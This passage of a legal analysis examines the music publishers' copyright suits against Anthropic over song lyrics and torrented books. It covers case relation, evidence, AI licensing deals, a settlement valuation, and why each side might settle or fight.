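The description is mostly accurate, but it is a weak defence. Sony and Warner own different songs, or different shares of the same songs, and a victory for Universal would pay them nothing. Nobody has brought a class action for music publishers, so each owner has to file its own case, and the cases will look alike. Bartz doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't bind other judges.

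If the cases overlap as much as Anthropic says, there is a good argument for giving them all to one judge. Under the local rule, cases are related if they concern substantially the same parties, property or events, and if separate judges would probably duplicate work or reach conflicting results. BMG said in its complaint that it would ask for its case to be treated as related, and Judge Lee now has that case.

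Sony and Warner's case seems to qualify too, since it involves the same defendants and the same downloads. Daily Journal's *Music publishers accuse Anthropic of pirating lyrics to train Claude* (2026) named Judge Chen alongside its report, which suggests that the case was first assigned to him. If he or another judge keeps it, two judges in the same district could again disagree about whether fair use excuses downloading from a pirate library, as Alsup and Chhabria did.

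Relating cases only puts them before the same judge. Each keeps its own complaint, evidence and trial, and settling one doesn't end the others.

### Evidence the Concord II publishers could use

Some of the documents cited in the later complaints could help in Concord II, though the complaints themselves aren't evidence. The most important document is Mann's answer to the amended complaint in that case. According to Sony and Warner, Mann admitted in it that he had discussed acquiring LibGen with Amodei and others, and that "Dr. Amodei approved" the torrenting.

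Defendants are generally bound by what they admit in an answer, so Mann would have trouble withdrawing this admission. Amodei isn't bound by it and can give a different account. "Approved" could mean that Amodei induced the download or merely allowed it. Still, the publishers no longer have to rely only on their own summary of Mann's deposition.

Sony and Warner also challenge Anthropic's statement that it trained no commercial model on the LibGen and PiLiMi files. They allege that a research model trained on those files generated "synthetic" text, which Anthropic used to train at least one commercial version of Claude. They say a model trained on the files also gave feedback to a commercial model during its training. These allegations are untested. If they are true, Anthropic's statement could still be literally correct, but pirated books would have contributed to a product it sells. But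 that link to Claude would also strengthen Anthropic's fair use defence for the downloads.

The new suits do less to strengthen the claim about Claude's answers, which still lacks an example from a newer model. Sony and Warner name six songs, including "Uptown Funk" and "California Gurls", whose lyrics Claude allegedly gave to outside users. These examples could help show that people other than the publishers' investigators received lyrics, but they come from filings in Concord I, which covers older models. Anthropic says BMG's six examples also come from Concord I, in an investigator's 2023 declaration, and that BMG itself says the later models have stronger guardrails.

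Round Hill has more promising evidence. It asked Claude to rewrite three of its songs for a modern audience, and Claude's replies described the results as very close to the originals, with the same structure and reused hooks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece*. A chatbot's description of its own output shouldn't count for much, and a court would need to compare the words of the songs. But if a recent version of Claude produced the rewrites, the Concord II publishers could try the same request with their own songs.

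Both August complaints also draw on conversations that Anthropic published in 2022 as a training dataset. In one conversation, Sony and Warner say, a reviewer chose an answer that quoted Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah" and rejected one with inaccurate lyrics. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's training once rewarded reciting lyrics accurately. However, the dataset predates every public version of Claude, and Anthropic has since added guardrails meant to discourage such recitation.

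### What music companies have licensed to AI developers

Most of the known music licences went to companies that generate music. Universal sued the song generator Udio in 2024, then settled in October 2025 and gave it a licence. Universal has also licensed KLAY, another music company. Warner's record company settled with Suno, Udio's main rival, in November 2025 and gave it a licence, but Universal and Sony are still suing Suno.

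BMG licensed its songs to Suno on 12 August 2026, in a deal that also settled Suno's earlier use of them. Less than two weeks before, a Munich court had ruled against Suno in a case brought by the German collecting society GEMA, though that judgment isn't final. BMG is still suing Anthropic, but the Suno deal suggests it is evidently willing to license its songs to an AI company it believes used them without permission.

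Music Business Worldwide gave no price for either Suno deal. Even if the prices were public, they would be hard to apply to Claude, because a song generator also needs recordings and tunes.

Sony and Warner say they have agreements with AI companies for the use of their compositions "on platforms with which Anthropic competes". If those platforms include a general chatbot, the agreement covering it would be the closest known equivalent to a licence for Claude. But Sony and Warner don't name the companies or the prices, or say whether the agreements cover training. An agreement to display lyrics in a chatbot's answers would be more like the deals publishers already have with lyrics websites.

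Round Hill names seven companies and services as proof of a working licence market, including ElevenLabs, Musical AI and GEMA's partner PLAI. Music Business Worldwide pointed out that PLAI had launched less than a month before Round Hill sued, and that GEMA says it is for tools that help people make music. More broadly, a market that exists in 2026 is weak evidence of what licences Anthropic could have bought when it collected lyrics in 2021, though it is more relevant to the newest models.

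These deals support the publishers' argument about lost training fees and would also affect the price of a settlement. The fee Anthropic would have paid for a licence is a natural starting point, and the publishers would want more than that to give up the chance of statutory damages.

The publishers would probably ask for two payments, one for past copying and one for future use. The authors' settlement covered only past copying, while BMG's deal with Suno covered both.

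### What a settlement might be worth

A rough way to value a lawsuit is to multiply each possible award by its probability and add up the results. Suppose the publishers in Concord II have these chances:

| Outcome | Award | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lose | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| They win on torrenting only | $18 million | 25% | $4.5 million |
| They win on training, without wilfulness | $90 million | 20% | $18 million |
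| They win nearly everything | $2.07 billion | 5% | $103.5 million |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **$126 million** |

The probabilities are invented and the awards are illustrative. The table shows how much the total depends on the least likely outcome. If its probability fell to 1% and the chance of losing rose to 54%, the total would be about $43 million. Two lawyers who agreed about almost everything else could be $80 million apart because one thought a huge verdict was more likely.

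The authors' settlement rate would produce $63.7 million, which is between those two figures. The publishers would say this is too low. Sony and Warner already argue that $1.5 billion was too small to deter a company as valuable as Anthropic. Anthropic could answer that it paid the authors for pirating whole books, while most of the songs in Concord II are in the case because it collected their lyrics from the web.

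### Why Anthropic might settle or fight

Anthropic settled Bartz about a month after Judge Alsup certified a class. The publishers in Concord II don't need a class because they are suing for themselves and listed their songs at the start, but they also can't use certification to put sudden pressure on Anthropic.

The lack of a class also makes settlement less attractive because, unlike the authors' agreement, one with the Concord II publishers would bind only the companies that signed it. Many songs have several owners. Sony and Warner say they own only part of "Uptown Funk", for example, so a deal with them would not release the other owners' claims. The amount Anthropic paid in the first settlement would also become the opening demand in every other case.

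A planned merger between BMG and Concord could make settlement a little simpler. The companies expected to combine in the last quarter of 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide. One owner would then control BMG's suit and Concord's share of both Concord cases, though Universal would still have to agree to settle its own claims.

Judge Lee's pending ruling on lyrics is probably the strongest reason for both sides to consider settling soon. Anthropic risks more than the $75 million maximum in Concord I, because all the other music companies would cite a ruling against it. But a ruling that training on lyrics is fair use would sharply reduce the value of all the music companies' training claims, so Anthropic may prefer to wait. It could still settle the torrenting claims afterwards for much less.

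Amodei and his co-founder Mann have their own reasons to want a settlement before depositions. The publishers can question Amodei under oath about what he approved in 2021 and 2022. If he denies approving the LibGen download, he will contradict Mann's answer.

The potential damages alone are unlikely to make Anthropic settle. It raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so even the full $3.08 billion would be less than 5% of the money raised. Uncertainty may concern it more, since it has been preparing to sell shares to the public. US accounting rules require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. Anthropic has two fair use rulings in its favour, so it could reasonably say that a loss over training isn't yet probable. A settlement would give investors a definite figure, but one that included a training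 licence might worry them more, because news publishers, authors and website owners could ask for the same.

### Why the publishers might settle or fight

The Concord II publishers could lose the torrenting claim to the three-year limit and the training claim to fair use, and recover nothing after years of legal fees. A settlement would remove that risk and, unlike a one-off award, could also bring them a regular income from Anthropic.

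The publishers also have to protect the prices they charge other licensees. If Universal accepted a small sum from Anthropic, other AI companies would object to paying more. A court ruling that training on lyrics requires a licence could be worth far more to the publishers than any award in this case, because it would strengthen their position with every language model developer. But if they continue the case, they risk a ruling that no such licence is needed.

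Round Hill says publicly that it intends to go to trial, and it hired Richard Busch, who won the "Blurred Lines" case for Marvin Gaye's family. Its chief executive, Josh Gruss, said the company would not accept a resolution that left songwriters and artists without "their rightful share of compensation", which doesn't rule out a settlement that pays them enough.
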